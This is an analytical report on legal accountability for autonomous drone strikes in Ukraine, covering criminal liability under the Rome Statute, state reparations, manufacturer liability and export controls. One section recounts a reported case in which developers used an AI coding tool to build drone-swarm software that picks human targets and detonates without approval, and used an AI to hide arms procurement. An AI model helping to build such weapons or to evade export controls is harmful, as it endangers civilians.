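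In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that an army can fight justly only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths it causes. In his view, it would be unfair to blame programmers who had warned the army that an autonomous weapon might attack the wrong target, or a commander for choices by the weapon that didn't follow from the commander's orders. Punishing the machine would be pointless because it can't suffer. Sparrow concludes that armies should not use autonomous weapons.

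Sparrow had in mind machines that learn from experience and act for reasons of their own. A drone that compares video with a fixed set of target classes is much closer to an ordinary weapon. Its commander greatly influences what it hits by choosing the classes, the area and the time of day.

In *Mind the Gap* (2015), Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic accepted that a court could convict an operator who deliberately used an autonomous weapon to kill civilians, but they were concerned about operators who had no such intention. They argued that the weapon can't commit a crime because it has no state of mind, so a commander can't be guilty of failing to prevent or punish one.

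Marta Bo, who works at the same institute as Castellanos-Jankiewicz, imagines a weapon programmed to attack tanks that instead attacks a bus full of civilians (*Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2022). Lawyers disagree about whether the Rome Statute treats an operator who could have called off the attack but didn't the same as one who launched it.

For a drone without a data link, that problem mostly does not arise. People can be guilty of failing to act only if they were able to act, and nobody can call back a drone that receives no signals. The prosecutor must instead look at the launch, which is plainly an act.

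Bo's other two concerns do apply to such drones. One is that neither the Protocol nor the Rome Statute contains a separate crime of striking without distinguishing between soldiers and civilians. Failing to take precautions isn't a crime under either treaty. Operators could therefore break the duty to verify targets without committing a crime, though a court might treat the failure as evidence that they meant to hit civilians.

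Judges have partly filled this gap by treating indiscriminate attacks as attacks on civilians, as the International Criminal Court did in the case of Bosco Ntaganda, a Congolese rebel commander. Bo points out that the two differ in kind, because a person who attacks civilians aims at them, while a person who fires indiscriminately usually risks hitting whoever is there.

Bo's remaining concern is an operator who realises that civilians are mixed in with the soldiers in an area, dismisses the danger and goes ahead with the attack. Under the strict reading of the Rome Statute, that isn't a crime unless the operator was practically certain that civilians would be harmed.

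In a town, 85% of the objects picked by the hypothetical software described earlier in this report were wrong. An operator who knew that figure and launched the drone anyway could hardly deny being aware that it would attack a civilian object in the ordinary course of events.

On a nearly empty stretch of front line, only 3% of its picks were wrong, so an operator who launches one drone there takes a small risk. But if a commander sends 100 such drones over several months, each attacks one object, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one attacks a wrong object is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%. The commander can be nearly certain that the campaign will include a wrongful strike, although each launch carries only a 3% risk. Castellanos-Jankiewicz's phrase about intent tied to a specific attack is most persuasive here, because prosecutors must charge particular attacks.

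Lowering the standard to *dolus eventualis* would often fail too, Bo found in earlier research on human-machine teams, according to the Asser Institute's *Autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute*. Working with automated systems changes what people notice and understand, so they may never form a clear idea of the risk they are accepting. That finding applies most directly to someone following a computer's recommendations on a screen. An operator who launches a drone with no data link has no such screen during the attack, but may have trusted a developer's claims about the drone's accuracy.

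Suppose a Russian soldier had raised his hands during the Bakhmut test and a drone had killed him anyway. Killing a soldier who has surrendered is a war crime only if the killer knew the facts that protected the soldier. The operators had no video, so they could not have known he was surrendering. A prosecutor might instead accuse them of denying quarter, but that crime consists of declaring or ordering that there shall be no survivors. Sending out a drone that can't recognise a surrender isn't obviously such an order.

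When Ukraine joined the court, it excluded war crimes by its own nationals from the court's jurisdiction for seven years. The Bakhmut test took place before that period began, so the exclusion may not cover it.

### The case against

Michael Schmitt, the law professor whose 2013 article Castellanos-Jankiewicz is answering, argues that a human can be responsible for an attack without controlling its last moments, because whoever programs the weapon or decides to use it can commit a crime in doing so. His argument works when the programming or the launch was itself criminal, but it doesn't cover an operator who chose a lawful target class and badly underestimated the weapon's errors, because the mental element of the crime is still missing.

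Bo and colleagues suggest that prosecutors could use a weapon's manual or test results to prove what an operator knew or intended. The legal review of a new weapon is likely to recommend where soldiers may use it, and the army can put those limits in the manual. If the manual restricts a drone to open country and an officer launches it over a city, the departure is evidence of intent or knowledge.

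Their study also explains why a commander should sometimes go free. If nobody could have foreseen what the weapon did, nobody had the state of mind that criminal law requires. Castellanos-Jankiewicz's commander, whose drone kills "unforeseeably", may be an example. Ordinary weapons cause such accidents too. The troubling cases are those where someone foresaw a serious risk, or would have foreseen it after proper tests.

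Bo and colleagues think most of the legal disputes are older than autonomous weapons, but they don't conclude that existing law is adequate. They think unpredictable weapons may make the disputes worse, and they expect investigators to find it harder to tell a design fault from a user's malice or an army's negligence.

Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, discusses the argument of Kevin Jon Heller, who defends autonomous weapons. Heller notes that criminal law already excuses a soldier who attacks a vehicle while genuinely believing it is an enemy tank. He argues that autonomous weapons create a new problem only if they widen this accountability gap, and he expects them to misidentify fewer targets than human soldiers do.

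Bo replies that nobody can make that comparison because there are no good statistics on how often soldiers hit the wrong target. Bo also rejects the idea that the existing gap is inevitable. Armies may describe a death as a mistake when a series of bad decisions led to it, and each person involved can believe that someone else was responsible. With software, more people are involved, including those who labelled its training pictures.

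Heller is right that an unpunished death doesn't by itself prove that the technology is at fault. But he compares only errors per attack. If autonomous drones let one operator launch many more attacks, the number of unpunished deaths could rise even if each attack became somewhat more accurate.

Burak Oktenli, writing for the Lieber Institute, thinks the existing law should be applied earlier, during the weapons review, rather than rewritten. If the design never required anyone to approve a target, a court can't find such an approval afterwards. An earlier check would help an army that wants to obey the law, but it would do less to restrain one that is content to have nobody approve the target.

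There is a gap in criminal liability, but it is narrower than the op-ed claims, because people still make decisions before an autonomous drone flies. The Rome Statute often doesn't punish them for taking a bad risk with civilian lives, whether they use a drone or a howitzer.

### Which crimes fit the Zaporizhzhia strike?

The best charge is attacking a civilian object. The prosecutor would have to prove that the accused directed an attack at the gas station, that it was a civilian object, and that the accused meant to attack it. If people chose that station before launch, as officials say, then they directed the attack at it, even if the software chose which of the station's tanks or pumps to hit.

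The crash does not matter either. Under the Rome Statute this is a crime of conduct, so the attack is criminal even if it damages nothing. Even if judges thought the attack was incomplete because the drone never arrived, Article 25 covers attempts that fail for reasons beyond the attacker's control.

Prosecutors have brought this kind of charge before. In 2024 the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for four senior Russian officials and commanders over missile strikes on Ukraine's power grid. The charges included attacking civilian objects and causing excessive harm to civilians. The four are accused of directing a campaign against a type of target, and the cases don't depend on who guided each missile in its final seconds.

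The defence would probably say that the accused believed the station was fuelling army vehicles. Under Article 32, a mistake of fact is a defence if it means the person lacked the necessary intent. The belief would have to be genuine, but the article doesn't expressly require it to be reasonable. A mistake about the law would normally be no defence, for example if the planners knew the station served local drivers but thought the law allowed attacks on any fuel supply.

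Members of the launch crew might also argue that they were following orders. Under Article 33, this excuses them only if they had a legal duty to obey, they did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. A technician who had heard from an officer that the station supplied tanks would have a better case than the officer who picked the station from a map.

The charge of attacking civilians is weaker. The three victims were sheltering near a building on the drone's route, and nothing published suggests that anyone aimed at them. A court would need evidence that the attackers wanted to hit the people beside the propane tank, not just burn the tank. A prosecutor could argue that sending explosives to a working gas station in the morning was also an attack on its customers and staff, and the pattern of attacks on gas stations might help to show that purpose.

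If the station had a military use, the prosecutor would turn to the crime of excessive harm. Judges would compare the advantage the planners expected with the harm they knew the attack would cause, such as deaths from a propane explosion. The actual death toll wouldn't decide the case, because the planners may not have expected a crash. The prosecutor would also have to show that the planners knew the harm would be clearly excessive. That is hard to prove, and armies rarely write such judgements down.

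The deaths would be easier to charge under the Protocol's broader standard. The crew might have acted wilfully if they knew that the drone could well crash among civilians and accepted that risk. The key evidence would again be the results of Russia's earlier trials in the city. If those results showed no sign of the risk, the crash may have been an accident for which nobody is criminally responsible, even though the attack on the station was a crime.

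A Ukrainian court might therefore be a more promising place for the case than The Hague. Ukraine's Criminal Code recognises a form of indirect intent, close to *dolus eventualis*, in which a person foresees a harmful result and knowingly allows it without wanting it. Ukraine can also try suspects in their absence, which the International Criminal Court can't do.

If a court convicted someone only of attacking the gas station, the deaths would still count in sentencing, because judges consider the harm to victims. The families might reasonably feel that this is not the same as a conviction for the killings. But it partly answers Castellanos-Jankiewicz's question, because people can go to prison for an attack that caused deaths even if nobody intended to kill.

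The programmers are less directly involved in the crime. Article 25 covers people who assist "for the purpose of facilitating" it, and training software to recognise propane tanks doesn't prove that purpose, since military depots have them too. A programmer who knowingly adapted the drone to attack city gas stations would be easier to charge. Bo and colleagues add that prosecutors must connect a developer's work to the armed conflict, which is difficult if the work was finished before the war. The connection would be easier to show for anyone who updated the Molniya's software during its trials.

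### Could the commander answer instead?

Anyone who orders a criminal attack, including a commander, is liable under Article 25. Command responsibility, under Article 28, makes commanders liable for crimes they did not order if they knew or should have known about them and failed to act.

Some lawyers see command responsibility as the way to close the accountability gap because its "should have known" standard is much lower than intent. Small Wars Journal states that commanders "remain legally responsible for the actions of the systems they employ".

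Article 28 doesn't go that far, because it makes commanders liable for crimes by forces under their control, and a drone can't commit a crime. Bo and colleagues report that some scholars would treat an autonomous weapon like a subordinate, at least if the commander can monitor it in real time, change its instructions and shut it down. Even on that view, a commander would not have enough control over a drone that has no data link.

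A commander can therefore be guilty under Article 28 only if a person under their command committed a crime. In Zaporizhzhia, the crew may have done so. If they knowingly attacked a civilian gas station, a superior who should have known about it and did nothing could be guilty. The attacks on other gas stations that summer would help show that the superior had reason to ask questions. A commander who learned of the strike only afterwards would still have had to discipline those responsible or report them.

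If the station had been a lawful target and the only failing had been poor software, Article 28 would not apply, because no subordinate would have committed a crime, even if a commander had carelessly approved an untested drone. So the lower standard of knowledge is unavailable in the cases where people most want to use it.

### Can investigators find out what the drone did?

Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that after a jammed mission it is "impossible to verify what the drones saw or targeted". The terrain images and target classes from Zaporizhzhia, which Meduza describes, show that this is not always true of targeting.

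He may still be right about what the fatal drone detected, since nobody has reported finding stored video from its flight or a log of the objects its software matched.

The lack of video matters little for the most promising charge, because the stored route is better evidence of which station people chose than video would be. In some respects it is also better than the testimony of a pilot, who might forget or lie.

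In other cases the list of target classes could be decisive. Suppose a drone destroys a bus. If "bus" is on the list, somebody probably meant the drone to attack buses. If the list contains only tanks, a recognition error is more likely, and the question becomes how common the operators knew such errors to be. The answer would be in test records held by the army or the manufacturer, not on the drone.

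Developers largely decide whether an autonomous drone leaves a record of what its camera captured. The drone's computer already processes the video, so they could have it save pictures and confidence scores. Bo and colleagues quote a 2018 British statement that such recordings might even improve accountability. However, the drone's explosion may destroy the only copy.

Oktenli writes that a good record could show whether the sensors agreed, what probability the software assigned to each match, when each step happened, and whether the software's output changed before it selected a target. The record couldn't show that the sensor data was true. If an enemy fed the drones false data for weeks, the records could be orderly but wrong.

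A court would also ask who had handled the files. Ukrainian experts could read them because they were not encrypted, but this also makes them easier to tamper with, which is another reason to let independent specialists copy them. Russia may respond to the publicity by encrypting the next version or programming it to erase itself.

Access to evidence depends on where a drone falls. Bo and colleagues note that outside investigators usually need the cooperation of the state they are investigating. In Zaporizhzhia, the victims' government obtained the attacker's computer. Near Bakhmut, any wreckage fell on or near Russian positions, while Ukraine kept the software and the orders. Neither side has an obvious reason to give an investigator the evidence it holds.

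### Is the deliberate soldier a legal fiction?

The two cases are poor examples of Castellanos-Jankiewicz's wider claim. The Russian planners apparently chose a gas station, prepared terrain images and loaded target classes. They had more time to deliberate than a soldier in a firefight or an FPV pilot with a few seconds to hit a moving truck. Near Bakhmut, too, people chose the area and launched the drones. In both cases, people made more of their decisions before the attack and fewer during it.

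Criminal law has never depended on a lone soldier making a single choice either. Article 25 covers people who act jointly, give orders, supply the means or contribute to a group's plan. Courts developed such rules because many people usually take part in war crimes. American drone strikes in the war on terror involved analysts, pilots, lawyers and commanders. This makes it hard to divide the responsibility, but it doesn't show that nobody made a decision. Implants that the US Army thought feasible by 2050 have little bearing on who should answer for an attack in 2026.

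AI systems that recommend targets to people support his claim better. Bo cites a report by the Israeli magazine *+972* on Lavender, software that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. One source said staff spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to check that it was a man. A human formally approved each attack but relied mostly on the software's output.

A court may blame the wrong person. Bo compares the problem to aviation, where investigators kept holding pilots responsible for accidents even as automated systems took over more of the flying. An officer with 20 seconds to approve a target could become a convenient defendant, while the people who set that pace and accepted the error rate escape attention.

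Bo expects prosecutors to rely less on proof that someone wanted to kill civilians and more on whether that person could foresee and understand the risk. As of May 2025, Bo knew of no prosecution for a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or another AI targeting system, so no court had yet decided how much risk is too much.

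## Could states and companies be made to answer instead?

Russia's responsibility for the Zaporizhzhia strike is much easier to establish than any individual's guilt, but nobody can yet make Russia pay. A court could make a company pay, at least in a country where the company has assets. But no court is known to have held a company liable for an attack by an autonomous drone, and in July 2026 a judge in Texas dismissed the most comparable lawsuits so far.

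Castellanos-Jankiewicz proposes his two remedies, enforceable duties for states and liability for companies, in a single sentence. He doesn't specify what the duties would be, who would enforce them, or whether a company would have to pay even if it had been careful.

### When must a state make reparation?

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the main rules in its 2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts. Courts treat most of the articles as customary law, although they aren't a treaty. A state is responsible if conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. It must then make full reparation, usually in money if it can't restore what it destroyed.

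Attribution is simple when an army carries out the attack. The conduct of a state's soldiers counts as the state's own, even if they exceed their authority or disobey orders. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict responsible for "all acts" by members of its armed forces. A party that breaches the Protocol or the Geneva Conventions must pay compensation "if the case demands".

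Autonomy changes little about a state's responsibility. Berenice Boutin, who works at the Asser Institute like Castellanos-Jankiewicz, treats military AI as something a state's forces use, so the results of using it count as the state's conduct (*State Responsibility in Relation to Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). The Lieber Institute article on drone swarms warns that responsibility can be spread among many people, from coders to commanders. That matters much less for a state, because investigators don't have to find out which of its people went wrong.

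Many breaches also require no proof of intent. The 2001 Articles contain no general requirement of fault, so state of mind matters only if the rule breached requires it. The duty to verify targets has no such requirement. If a crew skips an easy check and destroys a bus, its state owes compensation even though the crew may have committed no crime. Boutin adds that a state can be responsible before any attack if it develops or buys a system without making sure it can comply with the law.

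The International Court of Justice, the UN court for disputes between states, has applied these rules to an army. In 2005 it held Uganda responsible for killings and other abuses by its troops in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, whether or not the soldiers had exceeded their authority. In 2022 it ordered Uganda to pay $325 million.

If the gas station in Zaporizhzhia was civilian, the attack on it was the breach, and Russia owes reparation for the injury the attack caused, which should include the three deaths. The crash makes the deaths hard to charge as a crime, but it matters less for reparation, because it was a fairly predictable result of sending an armed drone past apartment buildings.

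Ukraine owes nothing for enemy soldiers it killed lawfully near Bakhmut. If it broke the law by using drones that couldn't recognise a surrender, and one of them killed a surrendering soldier, it would owe reparation even if the operators never knew about it. Russia isn't known to have claimed reparation for such a killing.

### Who could enforce a state's duties?

States already have extensive duties when they use autonomous weapons, so the more important part of Castellanos-Jankiewicz's proposal is the word "enforceable". Uganda had accepted the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction, but Russia has not accepted it in general. Ukraine has sued Russia there under treaties that give the court jurisdiction, such as the Genocide Convention, but these don't cover ordinary breaches of the law of war. The European Court of Human Rights can't hear complaints about Russian conduct after 16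 September 2022, when Russia stopped being a party to the European Convention on Human Rights.

The fact-finding commission established under Additional Protocol I could in principle examine the Molniya's computer. But it can investigate on its own authority only if both sides have accepted its competence, and Russia withdrew its acceptance in 2019.

The families could sue Russia in Ukrainian courts. In April 2022 Ukraine's Supreme Court held that state immunity, the rule that one country's courts normally can't try another country, did not protect Russia from claims by war victims. The rule is stronger elsewhere. In 2012 the International Court of Justice held that Italy had violated Germany's immunity by allowing lawsuits over Nazi war crimes. A family with a Ukrainian judgment would therefore struggle to collect from Russian state property abroad.

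A new treaty wouldn't solve this problem unless it also created a court or claims body that states couldn't avoid. Such a body would need the consent of the states that field these weapons, which have the most to lose from it.

A treaty could still make breaches easier to prove. Castellanos-Jankiewicz doesn't list specific duties, but a treaty might require armies to test a drone in conditions like those of the attack, limit its search area and keep a record of what it targeted. A claimant would find it much easier to show that a test report or log was missing than to show that a commander had failed to do "everything feasible".

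### Should a state pay when nobody was at fault?

Even with perfect enforcement, existing law would leave some victims without compensation. If an army tested its drone properly and chose a lawful target, but the software made a mistake nobody could have foreseen, the army may not have breached the law.

Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, proposed in *War Torts* (2016) that states should pay for the harm their autonomous weapons cause. A tort is a civil wrong for which the victim can claim damages. Crootof argues that these weapons could destroy a village or sink a cruise ship without any person acting intentionally or recklessly, and that criminal courts can't deal with such cases. In a 2022 article, she extended the proposal to all civilian harm in war, including harm from lawful attacks with ordinary weapons.

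The table compares what a state owes under existing law with what it would owe under each proposal.

| Event | Existing law | Crootof's 2016 proposal | Crootof's 2022 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A crew sends an autonomous drone to a civilian gas station and people die | Pays | Pays | Pays |
| A crew skips a feasible check and the drone destroys a civilian bus | Pays | Pays | Pays |
| A crew takes every feasible precaution, but the software mistakes a civilian bus for a tank | Probably doesn't pay | Pays | Pays |
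| A drone destroys the right tank and a fragment kills a passer-by, without excessive harm | Doesn't pay | Doesn't pay | Pays |

States have accepted liability without fault before. Under a 1972 treaty, a state that launches a space object must pay for any damage the object causes on the ground, even if the state was careful. A Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada in 1978, and the Soviet Union paid C$3 million in a settlement three years later.

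Requiring compensation regardless of fault suits opaque software because victims wouldn't need to explain why the software mistook a bus for a tank. It would also give armies a financial reason to reduce errors, including those that no court could call negligent.

But satellites seldom fall on people, whereas armies expect to cause harm in war. A government that foresees thousands of claims, many from its enemy's citizens, is unlikely to accept such a rule. A rich state might also treat compensation as a routine cost.

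Another practical weakness of the 2016 proposal is that it applies only to autonomous weapons, so a state whose drone also has a piloted mode could avoid paying by saying that a pilot had chosen the target. The 2022 proposal avoids disputes over who chose the target because it covers every weapon, but this also makes it far more expensive and harder to get states to accept.

Governments sometimes pay voluntarily. In 1996 the United States, without admitting liability, agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed when the USS *Vincennes* shot down their airliner. This compensated them for a mistake made with the help of a complex weapon system, but it took eight years and a case at the International Court of Justice.

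### What can the Zaporizhzhia families claim?

The relatives of Tetiana Bubynets, Oleksiy Svirin and Roman Karpiy can ask for compensation through a system that European governments are building for Ukraine. It starts with the Register of Damage for Ukraine, which the Council of Europe established in May 2023. The register has a category for the death of an immediate family member. Ukrainians have been able to file claims through Diia, the government's app and website, since April 2024, according to Ukrainian News' *Rada ratifies convention on establishment of international compensation commission for Ukraine*. It isn't publicly known whether these families have filed.

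The Register records claims but does not award money, which will be the job of the International Claims Commission for Ukraine. Just Security, an American law and policy site, describes the claims commission as an independent administrative body within the Council of Europe that will review and decide claims. The European Union's statement in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission signs Convention to establish the International Claims Commission for Ukraine* says the claims commission will also set the amount due in each case.

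The Commission doesn't fully exist yet, because the convention creating it needs 25 ratifications. Thirty-four states and the EU signed the convention on 16 December 2025, and others have signed since. ZMINA's *Agreement on Compensation Commission for Ukraine ratified by only 10* (2026) counted ten ratifications on 1 October and reported that about ten more countries had told Ukraine they planned to ratify soon. Ukrinform reported that Germany's parliament approved the convention later in October and that the government expected to ratify it by the end of the year. Unless many other countries ratified quickly in the autumn, the Commission still can't decide claims.

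The families' claims should be fairly simple once it can. The system covers damage from Russia's internationally wrongful acts in or against Ukraine since 24 February 2022, and the invasion itself was wrongful. Relatives would have to show that a Russian attack caused the death, but not who chose the target, what the software recognised, or whether this strike broke the law of war. They also wouldn't need to answer Castellanos-Jankiewicz's question about who intended the deaths.

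Getting the money is much harder. Russia has not joined the convention, and the EU's statement mentions only discussions about a fund through which Russia would pay.

After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, a UN commission paid victims about $52 billion from a share of Iraq's oil revenue. The Security Council could impose this on a defeated Iraq, but Russia can veto any similar resolution. Western governments have frozen roughly $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves, which could cover many claims. But such reserves have strong immunity under international law, and in December 2025 EU leaders decided to borrow money for Ukraine instead of using the reserves to back a loan.

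European governments could pay the families themselves and try to recover the money later. This would help the families but give Russia no reason to stop testing drones over cities. The system also covers only harm caused by Russia, so a civilian injured in Russia by a Ukrainian autonomous drone couldn't use it.

### Could the weapon's maker be liable?

Castellanos-Jankiewicz wants liability for the companies that "build" unpredictable weapons. Several companies may contribute to one drone. One assembles the weapon, another may write the recognition software, and a third makes a computer chip that also runs warehouse robots. These companies differ in how much control they have over the finished drone and in what they know about it.

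The weapon's manufacturer has the most control, but ordinary product liability is a poor fit for weapons, because a drone that destroys what its makers designed it to destroy isn't defective. If the Molniya had blown up a propane tank at the gas station, it would have worked as designed. Only its failure to clear the apartment building looks like a defect. The manufacturer would then be liable for the flight error but not for the worse decision, which was to attack a gas station.

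American law gives weapons makers further protection. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a supplier isn't liable under state law for a design defect in military equipment if the US government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government of dangers it knew about but the government didn't. The Court reasoned that the government, not a jury, should decide how to balance safety against combat performance.

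The families of people on the Iranian airliner sued the US government and the companies that made the *Vincennes*'s Aegis combat system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court rejected both sets of claims because the deaths arose from combat. The government eventually paid the families, but the companies did not.

These defences protect suppliers to the United States, so they wouldn't help a Russian manufacturer. But such a company probably has little property that a foreign court could seize, and a Russian court is unlikely to order it to compensate Ukrainians.

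The duty to warn in *Boyle* suggests a more limited rule that governments might accept. The developer of recognition software usually knows more about its errors than the army that buys it. A treaty could require states to make developers disclose their test results and to hold developers liable if they hide a known error rate. The Geneva draft assigns companies no responsibility, as Castellanos-Jankiewicz complains.

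### Who wrote the software?

Nobody has publicly identified who wrote the target-recognition software in the Zaporizhzhia drones. Readers of the op-ed could think otherwise, because its link for the three deaths leads to a *Guardian* briefing about Russian developers who used Anthropic's AI to build attack-drone software.

Anthropic, an American AI company, described these developers in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The developers used Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, to write and test software for a swarm of FPV drones. The drones were to share memory and coordinate even if some failed. A small onboard language model would decide whether to attack, observe or return to base. It could select targets, including people, and order detonation without human approval. The developers also trained an image classifier on Ukrainian combat footage to distinguish "enemy" from "friendly"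 equipment.

Anthropic judged that the people behind the accounts were probably a small freelance team with ties to a regional university, not a Russian state body. The team claimed funding from Russia's Ministry of Defence and two state-backed technology programmes, but Anthropic couldn't verify this. It banned the accounts.

Nothing published links this project to the strike on 6 July, and Anthropic's account of the case doesn't mention the strike. The designs differ. The team was working on coordinated FPV drones and had tested its code in simulation and on circuit boards. The Molniya is a fixed-wing aircraft, and the group over Zaporizhzhia transmitted no radio signals. The team began in mid-May, when Russia was already starting its trials in the city, and used a point in the Donetsk region for its demonstration strike. The two projects could still have shared code or people, but that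 is speculation.

Anthropic is the only source for this case, and it saw only the work the team did with Anthropic's tools. Even so, the case shows that a few freelancers can attempt software that once needed a larger organisation. If such a team sold a finished program to the Russian army, Russia would be responsible for how its soldiers used it. The team could be liable separately, but a court would have to find its members and connect their code to a particular death.

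Anthropic runs its AI models on servers it controls, so it can watch for misuse and cut off a customer, which a chip maker generally can't do after a sale. That makes it fairer to expect some monitoring from Anthropic. But the developers hid their location behind rented servers, and banning them didn't delete the code they had already saved. Courts could reasonably ask whether an AI company had sensible safeguards and acted on clear warnings, a much less harsh standard than making it pay for every misuse.

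The EU AI Act of 2024 doesn't fill this gap, because it exempts systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. One reason given in its preamble is that international law is the more suitable framework for AI in the use of lethal force. But international law mostly binds states and individuals, so the exemption leaves companies with few duties specific to military AI. The Act can still cover a program sold for both civilian and military use, but it regulates how companies develop and sell AI and doesn't itself compensate victims.

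### The lawsuits against chip companies

Ukrainian victims of Russian attacks have already sued technology suppliers. In December 2025, lawyers filed five lawsuits in Texas on behalf of dozens of civilians, according to B4Ukraine's *Lawsuit filed on behalf of Ukrainians killed and injured*. The defendants are the chip makers Texas Instruments, Intel and AMD and the distributor Mouser Electronics. Nvidia isn't among them. One complaint, over a Russian attack on a large children's hospital, accuses the companies of "willful ignorance" about where their products went, The Texas Lawbook reported.

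The victims argue in their lawsuits that the companies were negligent because they ignored signs that buyers were passing chips to Russia. This claim doesn't depend on whether the weapons were autonomous. RBC-Ukraine's *US tech giants fight lawsuit claiming their chips power Russian strikes* (2026) reports that the victims' lawyers compare the lawsuits with the opioid cases, in which courts considered whether drug companies had ignored warnings about their customers.

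At a hearing in May, described in *Tech Companies Make Their Case for Dismissing Ukrainian Tort Lawsuits* (Curriden, 2026), the companies' lawyers said that the victims hadn't shown whose chips were in the particular weapons, or that the chips got there through the companies' misconduct. They also argued that federal export law barred claims under Texas law, and that the victims had missed a two-year deadline to sue. The victims' lawyers replied that war suspends the deadline. When the judge, Sidney Fitzwater, asked how a court would know what ordinary care required, one of them said it could rely on "expert testimony and common sense."

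Fitzwater dismissed the case on 1 July, as Curriden reported in *Judge* (2026). He found that the victims hadn't adequately alleged causation. They had to show that the companies' conduct was a substantial factor in their injuries, and that the injuries wouldn't have happened without it. He rejected the argument about federal law, which may help later plaintiffs, though other judges don't have to follow him. There is no public report yet of an amended complaint or an appeal.

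The Zaporizhzhia families would have one advantage over the Texas plaintiffs if Ukrainian investigators can read the serial number on the fatal drone's computer module, because there would be no doubt who made it. Nvidia also had some warning, because Ukrainian military intelligence had reported finding its Jetson modules in Russian drones in 2025.

They would still have trouble proving causation. They would have to show that Nvidia did something wrong, such as supplying a distributor it had good reason to distrust, and that the three people would have lived if it hadn't. Nvidia could answer that Russia would have bought the module from another reseller or used a different small computer. It could also argue that a simpler drone might have hit the same wall.

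Another American case may have a better chance. Seven Ukrainian civilians are suing the network equipment maker Ubiquiti for more than $75 million, according to Pinsent Masons' *Ukrainians sue US manufacturer over use of tech by Russian drone ‘hunters’*. They say that Russian drone units used its radio antennas in attacks on them or their relatives. Their claims include defective design and aiding and abetting assault, according to *U.S. Tech Company Ubiquiti Sued*, a statement by their law firm, DiCello Levitt. The firm says the Russian unit behind one of the attacks later published the video, so the plaintiffs may be able to connect a known unit with the equipment it used. A drone with no data link doesn't need such antennas, so this kind of evidence would be missing in a case like Zaporizhzhia.

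Victims also can't rely on international law to sue companies in American courts. On 23 June 2026, the Supreme Court decided a case in which followers of the Falun Gong religious movement accused Cisco of building surveillance technology that helped China persecute them. According to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026), the court held that judges may not create new rights to sue for breaches of international norms, and that there is no liability for aiding and abetting such breaches. Arnold & Porter's *The End of the ATS Road* (2026) reports that the majority relied on the separation of powers and concerns about foreign policy. The Texas lawsuits use ordinary state negligence law, so the decision doesn't directly block them. But a treaty that only declared companies liable would probably not be enough in the United States, because Congress would have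 to create the right to sue.

### Do export controls do the job better?

Governments can also punish suppliers directly. The United States has banned unlicensed exports to Russia's military since 2022, and regulators can enforce the ban without proving that a particular chip killed a particular person.

The ban hasn't kept new American parts out of Russian weapons. Ukraine shot down a jet-powered Geran-4 attack drone on 12 August 2026, and its wreckage contained timing chips with an American company's markings and dates as late as March 2026, according to YAC News' *U.S. chips made in 2026 found in Russian attack drone* (2026). A chip made that recently can't be one of the many parts that the chip companies in Texas say Russia bought legally before the 2022 sanctions.

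Ukraine's sanctions commissioner, Vladyslav Vlasiuk, told the Kyiv Independent that Western parts usually pass through three or four intermediaries in other countries. About 60% of the foreign components in Russian weapons arrive via China, according to Ukrainian figures that The Insider cites. Anthropic's report describes a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau who used Claude to find intermediaries in China and Hong Kong and to write to suppliers without naming the real customer. Each request looked like ordinary business, which made the scheme difficult to detect.

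This supports the companies' argument that they can't control diversion. Investigating every buyer of a cheap, widely sold module like the Jetson Orin would be expensive, and the manufacturer may never have heard of the fourth intermediary. But the argument is weaker for the first sale, because a manufacturer chooses its distributors and can stop supplying one whose customers repeatedly turn up in Russian supply chains.

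American enforcement gives companies only a modest incentive to do this. Since January 2025, the US Commerce Department has imposed six corporate penalties over exports to Russia, totaling $5.6 million, YAC News reports. The department fined Applied Materials alone $252 million over exports to China. The official in charge of export enforcement told Congress that his bureau's penalties had risen more than 18-fold from 2024 to 2025, but that figure isn't limited to Russia.

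Stricter rules would also encourage Russia to switch suppliers. Chinese parts made up 65% of the foreign electronics in Russia's older Geran-2 by May 2026. In the newer jet-powered models, more than 70% were still American. American controls could therefore have more effect on those models, at least until Russia finds substitutes.

Ukraine's military intelligence agency wants governments to ban re-exports of listed goods to Russia and to increase liability for negligence, according to its database *Foreign components in weapons*. A negligence rule seems fairer for general-purpose chips than making the manufacturer pay for every attack. A company would be liable if it kept supplying a distributor after a government had linked that distributor to Russia or its own records showed a link, but not if a stranger resold one module from a student's robot kit.

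Victims would still have to prove causation under such a rule. Governments could help by requiring manufacturers and distributors to keep sales records by serial number and to give them to a court. In the Zaporizhzhia case, those records might show who bought the module, when, and whether anyone had already warned Nvidia about the buyer.

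## What was on the table in Geneva, and what did governments decide?

Early on 21 November 2026, the 128 member states of the CCW agreed to spend two years drafting an international instrument on autonomous weapons, but did not decide whether it will be legally binding. They will work from a text that the treaty's expert group adopted in September, which mostly restates the law of war. The text would have added few prohibitions to those that already applied near Bakhmut and in Zaporizhzhia.

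### The experts' text

In 2023 the member states asked the Group of Governmental Experts to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Leaving the instrument's nature open let governments that want a treaty work on the same draft as governments that don't. The Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch chaired the group, which met for 30 days over three years. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists four drafts from the final nine months, dated December 2025 and June, July and September 2026. The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September.

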